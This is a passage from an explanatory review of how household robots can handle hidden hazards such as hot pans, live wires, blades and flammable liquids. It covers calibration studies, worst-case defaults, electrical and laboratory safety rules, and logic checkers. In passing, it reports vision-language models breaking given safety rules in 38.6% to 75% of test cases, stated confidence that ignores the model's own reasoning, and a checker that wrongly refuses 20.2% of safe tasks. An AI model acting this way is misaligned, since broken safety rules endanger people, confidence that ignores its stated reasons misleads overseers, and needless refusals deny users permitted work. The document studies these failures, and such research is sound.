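Another method is to ask the model to state its confidence in words. *Seeing is Believing, but How Much?* (2025) uses prompts that tell a model to work through a problem and finish with an answer and a confidence score, such as 80%. This works with any model that produces text, but according to Lin and colleagues, models tend to be overconfident and give high, round numbers. Rounding is a serious problem when the probabilities are low. A model that rates its confidence in whole numbers from 0 to 10 cannot give a value between 0% and 10%, so it cannot show whether the chance that a pan is hot is above or below 0.75%.

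A developer can also ask the same question many times, with some randomness in the model's answers, and count how many agree. With 20 answers, the smallest estimate above zero is 5%. More answers give a finer scale, but they measure only how consistent the model is, and the same image and training can produce the same mistake every time. In the TouchBench experiments, three models mostly picked whichever clip came second, a habit that could produce consistent answers unrelated to the objects. When the answers are actions, the developer must also decide which ones count as the same. Lin and colleagues point out that this depends on an action's consequences as well as its wording.

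### How well VLAs predict their own success

Zollo and Zemel (2025), in *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, tested whether a VLA's token probabilities predict that it will complete its task. They ran four models (OpenVLA, MolmoAct, UniVLA and NORA) in LIBERO, which simulates tasks such as putting a tin of soup in a basket. Each model attempted four sets of tasks, with 500 trials per set. Compressed versions of OpenVLA brought the total to 22 combinations of model and task set. They measured each model's confidence before it moved as the average probability of the tokens it selected for its first action.

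The ECE ranged from 0.046 (MolmoAct, on a set where it succeeded in 93.6% of trials) to 0.381 (OpenVLA, on a set where it succeeded in 53.2%). A high success rate did not guarantee good calibration. NORA completed 96.0% of one set but had an ECE of 0.210 on it. Since confidence cannot exceed 100%, overconfidence can account for at most 0.04 of that error, so NORA must have been mainly underconfident. Even an ECE of 0.046 does not guarantee safe decisions. The invented pans have the same ECE, but the robot's loss on them was nearly four times what it could have been.

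Zollo and Zemel then tried two ways of improving the estimates. For a *prompt ensemble*, another model rewrote each instruction in 20 ways, and they averaged the VLA's confidence across the versions. The robot still followed the original instruction. OpenVLA's expected calibration error fell from 0.088 to 0.053 on one set of tasks, from 0.060 to 0.036 on another and from 0.151 to 0.116 on a third. MolmoAct's rose from 0.113 to 0.114. Averaging removes noise that comes from the choice of words, but rewording "hand me the pan" adds no information about the pan's temperature.

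The other method extends *Platt scaling*, which replaces a confidence c with 1/(1 + e^−(αc + β)). A developer chooses α and β to fit past cases with known outcomes. If a robot gives pans a 0.5% chance of being hot when 5% of them are, a correction like this could bring its estimate close to 5%. OpenVLA and MolmoAct produce separate tokens for seven parts of a movement, including the opening and closing of the gripper, and the ECE differed by up to a factor of two between parts. Zollo and Zemel therefore gave each part its own α and β, which they call *action-wise* Platt scaling. They fitted the correction on 20% of the trials and tested it on the rest. Action-wise scaling consistently beat a single correction for the whole movement, in some cases by almost 20%.

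Calibration improved until about halfway through a task, as the robot saw more of the scene, and then stopped improving or got worse. Zollo and Zemel explain that a model can assign a high probability to its next movement even after a mistake that makes success impossible. They sketch a rule that would stop the robot if its confidence was unusually low while it was close to an object. In a test with a wine bottle, the rule would have stopped one attempt before the robot knocked the bottle over, but it would also have interrupted an attempt that succeeded.

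The whole study took place in simulation, with tasks similar to those in the models' training. A forecast of success also doesn't measure safety. A robot that hands over a scorching pan without dropping it has completed its task, so a perfectly calibrated forecast of success could be 99% for a handover that burns someone.

### How well VLMs recognise unsafe situations

Farooq, Arrieta and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Vision-Language Models for Early Prediction of Unsafe Situations in Robotics*, came closer to predicting danger. They showed recordings from mobile robots to three small open VLMs, Qwen2.5-VL, InternVL and LLaVA-OneVision, and asked each to label the current situation as safe, potentially unsafe or unsafe. The recordings contained 34,912 frames, of which 4.06% were unsafe. A frame counted as unsafe if the robot had touched something or come within a set distance of a person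 or obstacle, between 0.35 and 0.6 metres depending on the recording.

Overall accuracy is close to useless as a guide for a robot that must avoid rare dangers. Qwen had the best accuracy, 73.37%, but labelling every frame as safe would have scored 71.6%. No model, with any combination of inputs, correctly labelled more than 1.06% of the unsafe frames, or about 15 of 1,419. In one of its more accurate configurations, Qwen detected no unsafe frames.

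The models did better at giving early warnings. Farooq and colleagues counted a label of "potentially unsafe" as a warning, and one InternVL configuration gave a warning before 84 of the 86 unsafe events. But even under the most generous time limit, 51 of these warnings came too early to be useful, 15 left the robot too little time to stop and 18 were well timed.

Farooq and colleagues also compared each model's confidence with whether its label was correct. Using only camera images, Qwen tended to be more confident when it was right (correlations of 0.29 to 0.35). InternVL's correlations were between −0.47 and −0.52 with the longest image histories, so it tended to be more confident when it was wrong. Those correlations became weakly positive when the model also received data about the robot's movement and its distance from obstacles. A developer who found InternVL's confidence helpful in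 one configuration could therefore be misled by it in another.

These models are small and were not trained for the task, so a larger or specially trained model might do much better. But the task was easier in one respect than judging whether a pan is hot, because a camera can often show that an obstacle is close.

### Whether stated confidence follows from the reasoning

A model may explain its estimate of danger by writing that it sees no steam and that the light on the hob is off. *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model's estimate depends on the observations it gives. The models in the test were predicting whether their own answers to image-based questions, most of them mathematical, were correct.

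Yang and colleagues compared versions of Qwen3-VL with and without training meant to improve their stated confidence. The training worked very well by the usual measures. Across ten sets of questions, it reduced the average ECE from 0.432 to 0.116 for the smaller model and from 0.402 to 0.081 for the larger one. It also improved ranking, raising AUROC from 0.537 to 0.764 for the smaller model and from 0.561 to 0.768 for the larger one.

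The researchers then altered the reasoning that came before the confidence score. When they replaced the smaller model's description of what it saw with a substantially different one, the score barely changed in about 40% of cases before the training and in 82% to 90% after it. When they blocked the trained models' access to all of their written reasoning, confidence rose on eight of the ten sets of questions for the smaller model and on nine for the larger. Confidence also did not reliably fall after a model wrote "wait" or "let me recheck".

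Yang and colleagues suggest that a model can achieve a low ECE by learning how often it is right on questions of a given difficulty, without examining the case in front of it. A less worrying interpretation of the blocking experiment is that the model's confidence may have come directly from the image and the question, which it could still use. But Yang and colleagues also cite Du and colleagues, who found that VLMs' confidence hardly changes when the image gets worse. In either case, someone checking a robot's decisions should not treat a sensible explanation as evidence that the accompanying probability is sound.

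### Estimates of heat, voltage, sharpness and flammability

None of these studies asked a model for the probability that an object was hot, live, sharp or flammable, and there appears to be no published test of whether such estimates are calibrated.

The closest study is *ThermEval* (2026), which tests whether vision-language models (VLMs) can read temperatures from thermal images. When asked for the temperature at a particular point, even large open models had average errors above 3.5 °C, compared with 2.73 °C for people, and some smaller models had average errors above 30 °C. When asked for the temperature of a whole region, one large model did better than people, with an average error of 1.51 °C. Two others sometimes ignored the image and answered 37 °C, the temperature of the human body. A robot that relied on such an answer could treat a hot pan as safe to touch.

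An average error does not show how often a model would mistake a dangerous temperature for a safe one. If 95 of 100 readings were wrong by 2 °C and the other five by 32 °C, the average error would be only 3.5 °C, but each of the five large errors could lead to a burn. *ThermEval* also gives the models a thermal image, and most household robots have no thermal camera.

Other studies of heat measure how well robots perform tasks. In *ThermoAct* (2026), a robot with a thermal camera has to find a cold can of cola, lift an overheated battery out of a moving row and turn off a hair straightener that has been left on. Yu and colleagues counted how often their robot picked up the correct bottle. Success in these tasks shows that a robot can use heat information, but a robot can choose the hotter of two bottles without estimating the chance that either would burn someone.

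### How many cases would it take?

A manufacturer could test a robot's low estimates by measuring pans that the robot gives less than a 0.75% chance of being hot. If 0.75% of such pans were hot, the chance of finding *n* cold ones in a row would be 0.9925^n, which falls to 5% when n is about 400. The manufacturer would therefore need to measure about 400 pans and find them all cold to show with 95% confidence that the true rate is below 0.75%. If one pan turned out to be hot, the manufacturer would need to measure about 630 in total.

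Even a good robot could easily fail this test. If 0.5% of the pans were hot, the rate would be low enough, but the robot would have only a 13% chance of finding 400 cold pans in a row. To show that a robot stays within the 0.1% limit suggested earlier, the manufacturer would need about 3,000 cold pans in a row.

Existing studies are too small to measure such low rates well. Zollo and Zemel divided each set of 500 trials into 12 bins to calculate the ECE, or about 42 trials per bin. Even if every trial in a bin had succeeded, the result would rule out only failure rates above about 7%. They used simulation because a study of the same size on real hardware would have taken thousands of robot runs.

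The 400 pans also need to be independent of one another. If somebody has just cooked with four pans, all four are likely to be hot, and measuring them provides little more evidence than measuring one. Even 400 readings from one kitchen on one evening could provide very little evidence about the next day.

A robot will not collect this evidence through normal use. When it estimates a 0.5% chance that a pan is hot, it hands the pan over without measuring it, and its developers may learn about a mistake only when someone gets burned. To collect the evidence, the developers would have to measure a random sample of the pans that the robot considers safe. The thermometer in the pan example would be too inaccurate for this, because its 10% false-alarm rate means it would read about 40 of 400 cold pans as hot.

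### What changes in a different kitchen

A robot's estimates can be accurate in the homes where its developers tested it and wrong elsewhere. Suppose that 2% of pans in the test homes were hot, and that the robot correctly gave a pan with no steam or other warning signs a 0.5% chance of being hot. It then moves to a restaurant where 20% of pans are hot. If hot pans look the same there as in the homes, and so do cold ones, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by (0.20/0.80) ÷ (0.02/0.98), or about 12. The correct estimate for an identical-looking pan is then 5.8%. The robot's camera and model haven't changed, so it still estimates 0.5% and hands over the pan when it should check it.

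If somebody knows the new rate, they can correct the robot's estimates with the same calculation. This doesn't work when the warning signs have changed. For example, a robot may have learned that a hob with no light showing is usually cold. A hob that has no residual-heat light can be hot with no light showing, and adjusting for the number of hot pans will not correct the robot's estimate.

Recalibration is similarly limited. Lin and colleagues stress that methods such as Platt scaling need past cases that represent the conditions the system will work in. Zollo and Zemel fitted and tested their corrections on trials from the same set of tasks, so their results do not show how well a correction would work in another home. They cite earlier research in which neural networks became less well calibrated when the test data differed from the training data.

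Software changes can also affect calibration. When Zollo and Zemel tested a version of OpenVLA that stored its parameters as 4-bit numbers to save memory, its ECE rose from 0.060 to 0.091 on one set of tasks and fell from 0.088 to 0.067 on another. A manufacturer that has measured 400 pans with one version of a model cannot assume that the result holds for the next version.

Averages across many homes can hide these differences. If 0.5% of plain-looking pans are hot in two-thirds of homes and 5% are hot in the rest, a robot that rates them all at 2% is perfectly calibrated overall, but its estimate is too high in the first group and too low in the second. With the penalties in the pan example, this does little harm, since a robot that estimates 2% checks the pan. If its threshold for checking were 3%, it would hand over pans unchecked, with a 5% chance of a burn in the more dangerous homes.

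## When is it right to assume the worst?

A robot that cannot trust its own estimate of the danger can set the estimate aside and treat an object as dangerous until something shows that it is safe. This is a *worst-case default*. Its counterpart in decision theory is the *minimax* rule, which compares the worst outcome of each response and picks the response whose worst outcome is least bad:

choose the action a that minimises max_s L(a, s).

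Here L is the loss and s covers everything the robot does not know, including whether a thermometer reading will be wrong. Expected loss weights each outcome by its probability, while minimax uses no probabilities.

In the pan example, handing the pan over has a worst-case loss of 100, from a burn. Checking first has a worst-case loss of 100.5, because the thermometer may miss a hot pan, and asking first has one of 101. Guarding has a loss of 2 whatever the temperature, so a robot following minimax would guard the pan. It would do this however unlikely the pan was to be hot, as it would under a rule that puts an infinite penalty on burns. It would also never check or ask, since any imperfect source of information might miss a hot pan, and without a trivet it would decline to hand over any pan.

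The rule of assuming the worst comes from game theory, where it makes sense because an opponent is trying to cause the worst outcome. No opponent sets the temperature of a pan, so the case for assuming the worst about objects must depend on what the robot would lose by trusting its estimates.

### When the default wins

In the calibration example, the robot gave 800 of the 1,000 pans a 0.5% chance of being hot when the true rate was 5%. The table shows how large that loss can be by comparing trusting the estimates with guarding every pan. Each row after the first changes one thing.

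| Case | Total loss if the robot trusts its estimates | Total loss if it guards every pan |
|---|---|---|
| Burn 100, guarding 2 | about 4,300 | 2,000 |
| Guarding costs 10 | about 4,600 | 10,000 |
| A burn counts as 20 | about 1,050 | 2,000 |
| Estimates corrected | about 1,130 | 2,000 |

Assuming the worst is best only in the first row, where the harm is severe, the guarded action has little downside and the estimate is poor. If any of these conditions fails, the robot does better to use its probabilities. The last row matters most for developers, because it means a worst-case default can be right for a new robot and wrong for the same robot a year later, once somebody has measured how often its low estimates are wrong.

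### The electrician's default

Electrical work meets all three conditions. A shock can kill, an electrician can usually cut the power, and nobody can see voltage. *Selection and use of work practices* (2022), section 1910.333 of the US Code of Federal Regulations, requires employers to de-energise live parts before anyone works on or near them. Workers must still treat disconnected parts as energised if nobody has locked or tagged the switch.

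The rule sets out how a part stops counting as live:

1. Workers disconnect the circuit from every source of electricity. They may not rely only on a push button, a selector switch or an interlock.
2. They release stored energy, for instance by discharging capacitors, which they must treat as energised while they handle them.
3. They put a lock and a tag on each disconnecting device, so that nobody can restore the power without undue force or tools. The rule allows a tag alone, or a lock alone, only under extra conditions.
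4. A qualified person operates the equipment's controls, or verifies in some other way that it cannot restart.
5. A qualified person tests the parts that workers will be exposed to. This test must also look for voltage that nearby conductors have induced or that is feeding back from another circuit.

Above 600 volts, the person must also check the tester immediately before and after the test. Under Keene State College's lockout procedure, staff try the tester on a known source of voltage, test the machine, and then try the known source again. They do this because a broken tester can read zero even when the wire is live.

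The rule is to treat a wire as live until its circuit has been locked and tested, so nobody has to estimate the chance that it is live. The lock keeps the test result valid by stopping people from restoring the supply afterwards. Minimax would still treat the wire as live, because even a tested and locked circuit has some tiny chance of being live.

A household robot could assume that a bare wire is live much more easily than it could establish that the wire is dead. It may be able to hold a tester against the wire, but it would also have to find the right breaker, lock it and count as a qualified person. Until it can do all of that, it has to keep treating the wire as live.

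### Unknown chemicals and hot surfaces

Laboratories use a similar default. The laboratory standard in the Code of Federal Regulations (2018) requires employers to assume that any by-product of unknown composition produced in their laboratory is hazardous, and to handle it under the laboratory's written safety plan. A non-binding appendix goes further and advises staff to assume that every substance of unknown toxicity is toxic and that a mixture is more toxic than its most toxic ingredient.

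The binding definition of a hazardous chemical covers dangers to health, and the standard lists flammability separately as a physical hazard. A robot that followed only the health rule would keep an unmarked bottle away from people's mouths but might still leave it beside a gas burner.

For heat, there are published figures for where the danger begins. The standard is ISO 13732-1, which, as ISO (2006) summarises it, gives temperatures at which hot solid surfaces burn skin, for contacts of half a second or longer. It sets no legal limits and does not cover pain. CENELEC's *Temperatures of hot surfaces likely to be touched* (2007), a guide from the European committee for electrical standards, reproduces its thresholds for longer contacts:

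| Material | 1 minute | 10 minutes | 8 hours or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metal, bare or coated | 51 °C | 48 °C | 43 °C |
| Ceramics, glass and stone | 56 °C | 48 °C | 43 °C |
| Plastics | 60 °C | 48 °C | 43 °C |
| Wood | 60 °C | 48 °C | 43 °C |

Each figure marks the boundary between no burn and a superficial partial-thickness burn, which destroys the outer layer of skin but spares the hair follicles and sweat glands. Metal burns skin at a lower temperature than wood does because it transfers heat faster. The rate depends on *thermal inertia*, the product of density, thermal conductivity and specific heat capacity, which is about 700 times higher for steel than for wood. After ten minutes of contact, the burn threshold is the same for both materials.

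For contacts of up to ten seconds, the thresholds are higher, and the standard gives each as a band, partly because skin varies in thickness and moisture. CENELEC advises designers to pick a temperature near the bottom of the band when people are likely to touch the surface, and requires this when children can. The guide also gives contact times for different groups of people. A healthy adult who touches something hot by accident lets go within 0.5 to 1 second, but a child under two may hold on for 15 seconds, so a surface that is safe for the robot's owner can burn a small child.

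A handover is deliberate, so even an adult will hold the pan for longer than that. ISO's draft standard *Ergonomics of the thermal environment* (2004) notes that intentional contact calls for a longer period than accidental contact. It also explains that the thresholds assume a worst case, in which the surface stays at the same temperature throughout. For a robot that passes someone a pan with a bare metal handle, 51 °C is a reasonable definition of "hot", and 43 °C a cautious one.

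### Guarded actions for each property

A default that says only "dangerous" does not tell the robot what to do, so each property needs its own guarded action.

| Hidden property | Guarded action | Does waiting help? |
|---|---|---|
| Heat | Put the pan on a trivet, away from the edge, and warn the person | Yes, once the heat is off |
| Voltage | Keep people, metal and wet cloths away from the wire, or cover it with an insulating barrier | No |
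| Sharpness | Carry the object in a tray and set it down with the handle towards the person | No |
| Flammability | Keep the container closed, upright and away from flames and hot surfaces | No, and vapour can build up if it is open |

Where the robot puts the pan matters as much as whether it uses a trivet. CENELEC gives the average height of fingertip reach as 1 metre for children under two and 1.5 metres for those under six. Many worktops are about 90 centimetres high, so a toddler may be able to touch a pan at the front edge.

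If the robot waits instead, the 180 °C pan in the earlier cooling example reaches 51 °C after about 25 minutes and 43 °C after about 29. A robot that doesn't know the starting temperature or the rate of cooling can assume a hotter start and slower cooling. A pan that started at 250 °C would take about 30 minutes to reach 51 °C, or about 60 if it also cooled half as fast. The rate of cooling matters more than the starting temperature, so recognising a heavy iron pan helps the robot more than working out what somebody cooked in it. If the hob is already off when the robot finds the pan, it should start timing from then.

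A wire stays live as long as the supply is on, so waiting does not make it safe. The electrical rule therefore relies on locking the power off and testing that it is off, and where workers cannot cut the power it requires insulation, barriers or distance. Some of its provisions apply directly to a cleaning robot. The Code of Federal Regulations bars employees from doing housekeeping where they might touch live parts, unless there are adequate safeguards, and restricts the use of steel wool and conductive liquids nearby. It also forbids reaching blindly into places that may contain live parts, which would rule out a robot feeling behind a cooker for a dropped spoon.

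### Where the rule breaks down

Almost anything might be dangerous. A mug may have just come out of the microwave, a water bottle may contain bleach, and a fault can make a toaster's metal case live. Suppose a robot handles 200 objects a day and one in 10,000 would hurt somebody as badly as a hot pan. Taking precautions with all of them adds 400 to the daily loss, while handling them normally adds 2.

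A worst-case default therefore needs an observable trigger, as the human rules have. The electrical rule generally does not require cutting the power below 50 volts to ground, if leaving it on does not increase the risk of burns or electric arcs. The laboratory rule applies to by-products of unknown composition and leaves the rest to ordinary classification. A robot's trigger should be something its camera can see, such as a pan on or near a hob, exposed copper or an unlabelled bottle.

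Even if a robot has a good rule for when to assume the worst, two worst cases can require opposite actions. Suppose a curtain is on fire beside a sleeping person, and the only liquid the robot can reach is in an unmarked bottle. Pouring it on the fire may save the person if it is water, but may kill them if it is white spirit. Not pouring it may also kill them, because the fire may spread. Minimax compares only the worst outcome of each action, and here those are the same, so it cannot choose between them even if 999 out of 1,000 such bottles hold water. The robot should first wake the person and raise the alarm, which is right whatever the bottle holds, but it will not always have an option like that.

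Safety rules for people run into the same conflict. Cutting the power protects an electrician, but it can also switch off life-support equipment, an emergency alarm, ventilation or lighting. In these cases, the electrical rule lets employers leave the circuit live and protect workers in other ways. The appendix to the laboratory standard notes that some laboratories resist sprinklers because of electrical equipment or materials that react with water. It advises that sprinklers are still generally safer, because a fire big enough to set them off could do far more damage than the water. Assuming the worst could not have settled either question, so the rule-makers compared how bad the two dangers were and, for sprinklers, also which was more likely to matter.

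### Limiting the worst case

One way to repair the default of assuming the worst is to ignore possibilities that are too unlikely. Physics rules out some of them. A toy that runs on two small batteries cannot put mains voltage on its wires, and a pan cannot be hotter than its hob can make it. A numerical limit is harder to defend, because the default was meant for cases where the robot's probability estimates are poor. It can also hide danger if it applies to each possibility separately. If the limit is 0.01% and an object could hurt someone in 20 separate ways, each with a probability of 0.009%, the robot ignores all of them, even though their combined probability is about 0.18%. A limit should therefore apply to the total.

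A second approach gives the robot a range of probabilities instead of a single number. The robot chooses the response whose highest expected loss across that range is lowest. In the pan example, no response's expected loss falls as the pan becomes more likely to be hot, so the robot uses the top of the range. If the range is 0% to 100%, this is close to minimax and the robot guards. If the range is 0.1% to 5%, the robot checks, because the highest expected loss is 1.04 for checking, 2 for guarding and 5 for acting.

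The range can come from measuring pans that the robot considers safe, as in the earlier test of 400 pans. For tests in which every pan is cold, the table shows the highest rate of hot pans still plausible at 95% confidence and the response that follows from the pan penalties.

| Pans measured, all cold | Highest plausible rate | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | Guard |
| 10 | 26% | Guard |
| 20 | 14% | Ask |
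| 100 | 3% | Check |
| 400 | just under 0.75% | Act |

On this view, a robot should assume the worst before it has any evidence, and rely on that assumption less as evidence comes in. In an unfamiliar kitchen, where earlier measurements may not apply, it should move back up the table. A range of probabilities can also settle the case of the burning curtain. If somebody has established that between 0.1% and 1% of such bottles hold spirit, pouring is disastrous at most 1% of the time, which is far better than leaving a fire that will probably spread.

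The third repair ties the default to a class of object. For example, the robot could treat every pan within a metre of a hob as hot until it has stood for an hour with the heat off. The robot has to recognise pans and hobs, but it doesn't have to detect heat or estimate a probability while it works, and an inspector can read the rule. However, the rule doesn't cover hot objects outside the class, such as a hair straightener left on a bed, which is as hot as many pans.

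Class rules are the best starting point for a household robot, and measured ranges should replace them where somebody has collected enough cases. This assumes the robot's software will follow the rules it is given.

### Do models follow safety rules?

Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, tested this with ASIMOV-2.0, a set of safety tests from Google DeepMind's robotics group. One part pairs 164 generated images with written rules about what the robot may do, such as a limit on the weight it can lift. The model has to point to objects the rule allows it to handle, and it fails if any point lands on an object the rule forbids.

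The models, which date from September 2025 or earlier, broke the rules in 38.6% to 75% of cases. They had the most trouble with rules about the shape and type of the gripper. Thermal rules accounted for 10.8% of GPT-5's violations, but we can't tell whether it handled heat better or worse than other subjects without knowing how many of the test cases were thermal.

A model can identify a hazard correctly and still break a safety rule. In one example, the rule forbade touching anything hot from friction, and the image showed a climbing rope that was smoking and glowing. The model identified the hot section of rope but then pointed to it, because it had misread the request for permitted objects as a request for forbidden ones.

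More reasoning before the answer generally reduced violations, especially in smaller models, though the GPT models did not improve consistently between medium and high effort. Training helped more. Jindal and colleagues trained a version of Gemini Robotics ER 1.5 on 200 further pairs of images and rules, with worked reasoning that listed every object and marked it as allowed or forbidden. They then used reinforcement learning to penalise points that fell on forbidden objects. The resulting model had a lower violation rate than any of the others, and its reasoning was half as long.

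These tests leave out hidden properties by design. The researchers kept an image only if at least 80% of human raters agreed that it showed an object breaking the rule, so people could see the problem in the picture. A glowing rope is easier to judge than a pan that looks cold but may be hot. The violation rates measure how well models apply a rule to visible facts, and a robot will probably do no better when it can't see the facts.

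Google reports that its Gemini Robotics ER 2 model outperforms its predecessor and other frontier models on Safety Instruction Following, which tests whether a model keeps to physical constraints while it reasons. It also reports that the model stopped a humanoid robot when a person came near and resumed work once the area was clear. This rule, too, has a trigger the camera can detect, since a nearby person is visible. Google has also introduced a test of whether a model can enforce safety constraints on a vision-language-action (VLA) model and ask a person for clarification. This is closer to what a robot must do when it cannot see whether an object is dangerous.

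### Checking the plan with logic

A developer can also have a separate checker enforce the safety rules instead of relying on the model. *Grounding Generative Planners in Verifiable Logic* (Wu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a checker that compares each plan with formal safety rules before the robot carries it out. A language model drafted the rules from safety documents and a human expert approved them, producing 92 rules in two days. A separate description of the scene lists the objects and their properties, such as "hot" or "made of metal".

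The checker returns one of three verdicts. If the plan is safe, the robot proceeds. If it is unsafe, the checker gives the reason, for example that the microwave is on and the pot inside is metal, and the planner tries again. If the scene description lacks a fact needed to decide, the checker returns "unknown" and the system asks the user. The system therefore keeps "not known to be hot" separate from "not hot". Many planning systems treat any missing fact as false, so they count a pan as cold if nobody has recorded it as hot.

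In simulated household tasks, none of the system's plans included a hazardous action, and it completed 77.3% of the goals. The same kind of planner working alone included hazardous actions in 11.9% of its plans and completed 56.8% of the goals. Adding the rules to that planner's prompt reduced the share of hazardous plans to 0.9% and raised completion to 70.5%, so much of the benefit came from having good rules. The checker's explanations also helped, as the full system wrongly refused 20.2% of safe tasks, compared with 33.0% when the checker rejected plans without giving reasons.

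Wu and colleagues obtained these results with scene descriptions that people had verified by hand. If a pan was hot, the description included that fact. On 30 test scenes, their own perception system was 76.3% accurate, so a robot that relied on it would often give the checker wrong facts.

The system's response depends on the kind of error. When Wu and colleagues inserted contradictions, such as an object listed as both plastic and metal, or gaps, such as an unknown liquid, the system always stopped and asked. But if the perception system labels a hot pan as cold, the description contains no contradiction or gap, so the checker approves the handover. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the checker cannot catch a hazard that the perception system misses, and they chose a slower perception system partly because they preferred false alarms to misses.

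This error is to be expected for hidden properties, because the perception system has a vision-language model assign their labels from cropped images. Better logic cannot correct a wrong label. A developer could instead prevent the perception system from labelling an object "cold" from a colour image alone, and leave the temperature unknown until a thermometer or a person supplies it. The checker would then ask about every pan whose temperature mattered to the plan, unless a class rule identified pans it could safely ignore.

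## When should the robot check first, and how can checking itself be made safe?

People often tap a pan's handle to find out whether it is hot, but a robot cannot simply copy them. Touch is the obvious test for heat, voltage and sharpness, but it is also how all three cause injuries. The obvious test for flammability is to light something, which can start a fire.

Some of these tests are safer for a robot than for a person. A steel probe can rest against a pan at 180 °C without damage, although a rubber fingertip may melt. Testing for voltage is harder, because a metal gripper on a live wire can bring the robot's frame up to mains voltage and endanger anyone touching the robot. A robot feeling for a knife's sharp edge may knock the knife off the worktop. Like a guarded action, a check therefore has to stay safe even if the object turns out to be dangerous.

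### Starting with the safest check

The robot can recall what happened earlier, look again, use a non-contact sensor, or make a *guarded touch*. A guarded touch is a brief contact through a part that can withstand the danger, with limited force and nobody within reach. The table gives an example of each method for the four properties.

| Hidden property | Recall | Look again | Contactless sensor | Guarded touch |
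|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat | Was the hob on in the past hour? | Steam, or a residual-heat light | Thermal camera or infrared thermometer | Steel probe against the handle |
| Voltage | Has anyone locked off the circuit? | Where the cable leads | Detector held near the wire | Insulated tester, within the limits of the electrical rule |
| Sharpness | Did it come from the knife drawer? | A view from the side | Close-up laser scan | Edge pressed into a foam block |
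| Flammability | Who filled the bottle, and from what? | A label or hazard symbol | Vapour detector | None |

The robot should work from left to right, because a safe check can make a riskier one safer. Suppose that touching the pan always gives the right answer and takes as much time as a thermometer reading, a loss of 0.5. If the pan is hot, the touch also ruins a fingertip, a loss of 10, and the robot then guards the pan, a loss of 2. If p is the probability that the pan is hot, the expected loss is 0.5 + 12p. At 20%, touching the pan first has an expected loss of 2.9, which is worse than guarding it without any check. If the robot uses the thermometer first and it reads "cold", the probability falls to 1.4%, and touching the pan then has an expected loss of only 0.66, against 1.37 for handing it over. Guarding the pan after a "hot" reading and touching it after a "cold" one has an expected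 loss of 1.52 overall, compared with 1.82 for asking a person, the best single response at 20%.

In *ThermoAct*, Im and colleagues describe a robot that checks temperature in this order. It estimates an object's temperature with an infrared camera, then measures it precisely by touching the surface with a gripper that contains a sensor. The robot also needs protection while its arm approaches the object. In the experiment with hot and cold water bottles, Yu and colleagues added a filter that limits the arm's movements around a heated object that had not appeared in training. A robot could use such a filter to keep its arm away from a second hot pan while it measures the first.

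The robot should stop checking when no remaining check could change its response, or when the drawbacks of the next check, including its own risk, outweigh the loss it is likely to prevent. If the pan still has more than a 2% chance of being hot at that point, the robot guards it, asks or declines. The robot also needs a fixed limit on the number of checks, since its estimate of the loss another check would prevent may be wrong. If a check gives no reading, the property remains unknown.

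### Remembering and looking around

A robot needs no new hardware to remember what it has seen or to look again, but many current models do both badly. *ActiveArena* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents 35 simulated tasks that a robot cannot solve from its first view. Objects lie in a half-circle around the robot, sometimes on two levels, so it has to turn its head or torso to find them and remember the ones that leave its view. In some tasks it also has to handle an object to learn about it, such as turning a can to read the production date.

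The models learned from 100 demonstrations of each task. The best one completed 63.0% of trials in familiar scenes and 47.6% in scenes with new backgrounds, different lighting and more clutter. On the tasks that required handling an object to reveal information, it completed only 31.6% in familiar scenes and 27.2% in the changed ones.

Without memory, a similar model did much worse, completing 27.4% of trials in familiar scenes and 6.1% in new ones. The choice of what to store also mattered. The best model saved an image at regular intervals. A version with room for the same number of images, but which saved one only when it predicted that a new part of the task had begun, completed 28.1% and 16.0%. A robot that stores images only when its own task changes may also have no record of a hazard, such as someone turning on the hob while it was folding towels.

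When Li and colleagues removed the robot's control over its viewpoint, success fell below 0.4%. They had designed the tasks to be nearly impossible from a fixed view, so this result mostly confirms that the design worked. In about nine out of ten of the best model's failures, the final view contained every relevant object, but the robot still chose or moved wrongly. On eight tasks with a real robot, the same model succeeded in 55.6% of trials, compared with 23.8% for a well-known model without memory.

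All these figures count completed tasks, and nothing in the tests could burn or cut anyone. *Active Visual Perception* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a review of robots that choose their own views, argues that task success alone cannot show that a robot chose its observations well. It recommends comparing the robot's method with simpler ways of looking, and counting the resources and risk involved in getting each view.

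### Trying things out before planning

Fang and Ke's planner, InfoSeeker, gathers information before it plans, partly by experiment. In one simulated task, Fang and Ke reversed a robot's controls so that "left" moved it right. InfoSeeker tried all four directions, noted where the robot went, and planned accordingly. In another task, they added a constant error to every position a robot arm was told to reach. With Gemini Flash 2.0, InfoSeeker succeeded in 80% of those trials and the other methods in at most 6%. With GPT-4o, the gap was much smaller, 22% against 12%.

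Fang and Ke also tested whether a warning would be enough. In the block-stacking task where the agent does not know what it is holding, they gave the other planners the same description of what might be uncertain. The best reached 28%, against 62% for InfoSeeker. A developer who adds "the pan may be hot" to a robot's instructions should therefore not assume that the robot will check.

The task most like handling an unmarked bottle was mixing paints from tubes with wrong labels. InfoSeeker, a planner built to check its assumptions, succeeded in 36% of trials with GPT-4o and 14% with Gemini. The next best method with GPT-4o succeeded in 10%.

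These are text simulations, again scored on task success, and a bad experiment wastes only a step. In a kitchen, trying an action to see what happens can mean touching a pan to find out whether it burns. Such a planner would need a list of permitted checks, like those in the table, and should not invent its own.

### Making later steps depend on the check

A planner can also contain rules that prevent a risky step until a check has succeeded. Yuan and Holladay (2026), in *I Won't Know Until I Try*, describe one for properties that a robot can discover by handling things: whether an object moves, a pen has ink, a drawer opens or a container is empty. In their main example, the robot has to put every movable object on a mat, and does not know whether a mug is fixed to the table. The planner works as follows:

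1. It keeps two facts about the mug. CheckedMovable means that the robot has tested it, and IsMovable means that the test succeeded. If both are missing, the answer is unknown. If only CheckedMovable is present, the robot has tested the mug and found that it does not move.
2. Every action has *preconditions*, which must hold before the robot can carry it out. Picking up the mug requires IsMovable, so the planner has to put a test push before it.
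3. The planner gives the push *optimistic effects*. For planning purposes, it assumes that the push will succeed and make both facts true. This lets it write one complete plan without preparing for every possible result.
4. The robot pushes the mug and observes what happens. If the force passes 10 newtons, roughly the weight of a litre of water, and the mug has not moved, the robot backs off and records only CheckedMovable. That fact also stops it from repeating the test.
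5. The planner removes the steps that are no longer possible and drops the mug from the goal. It then looks for a short series of actions that leads to a later step in the old plan, and starts again from scratch only if it finds none.

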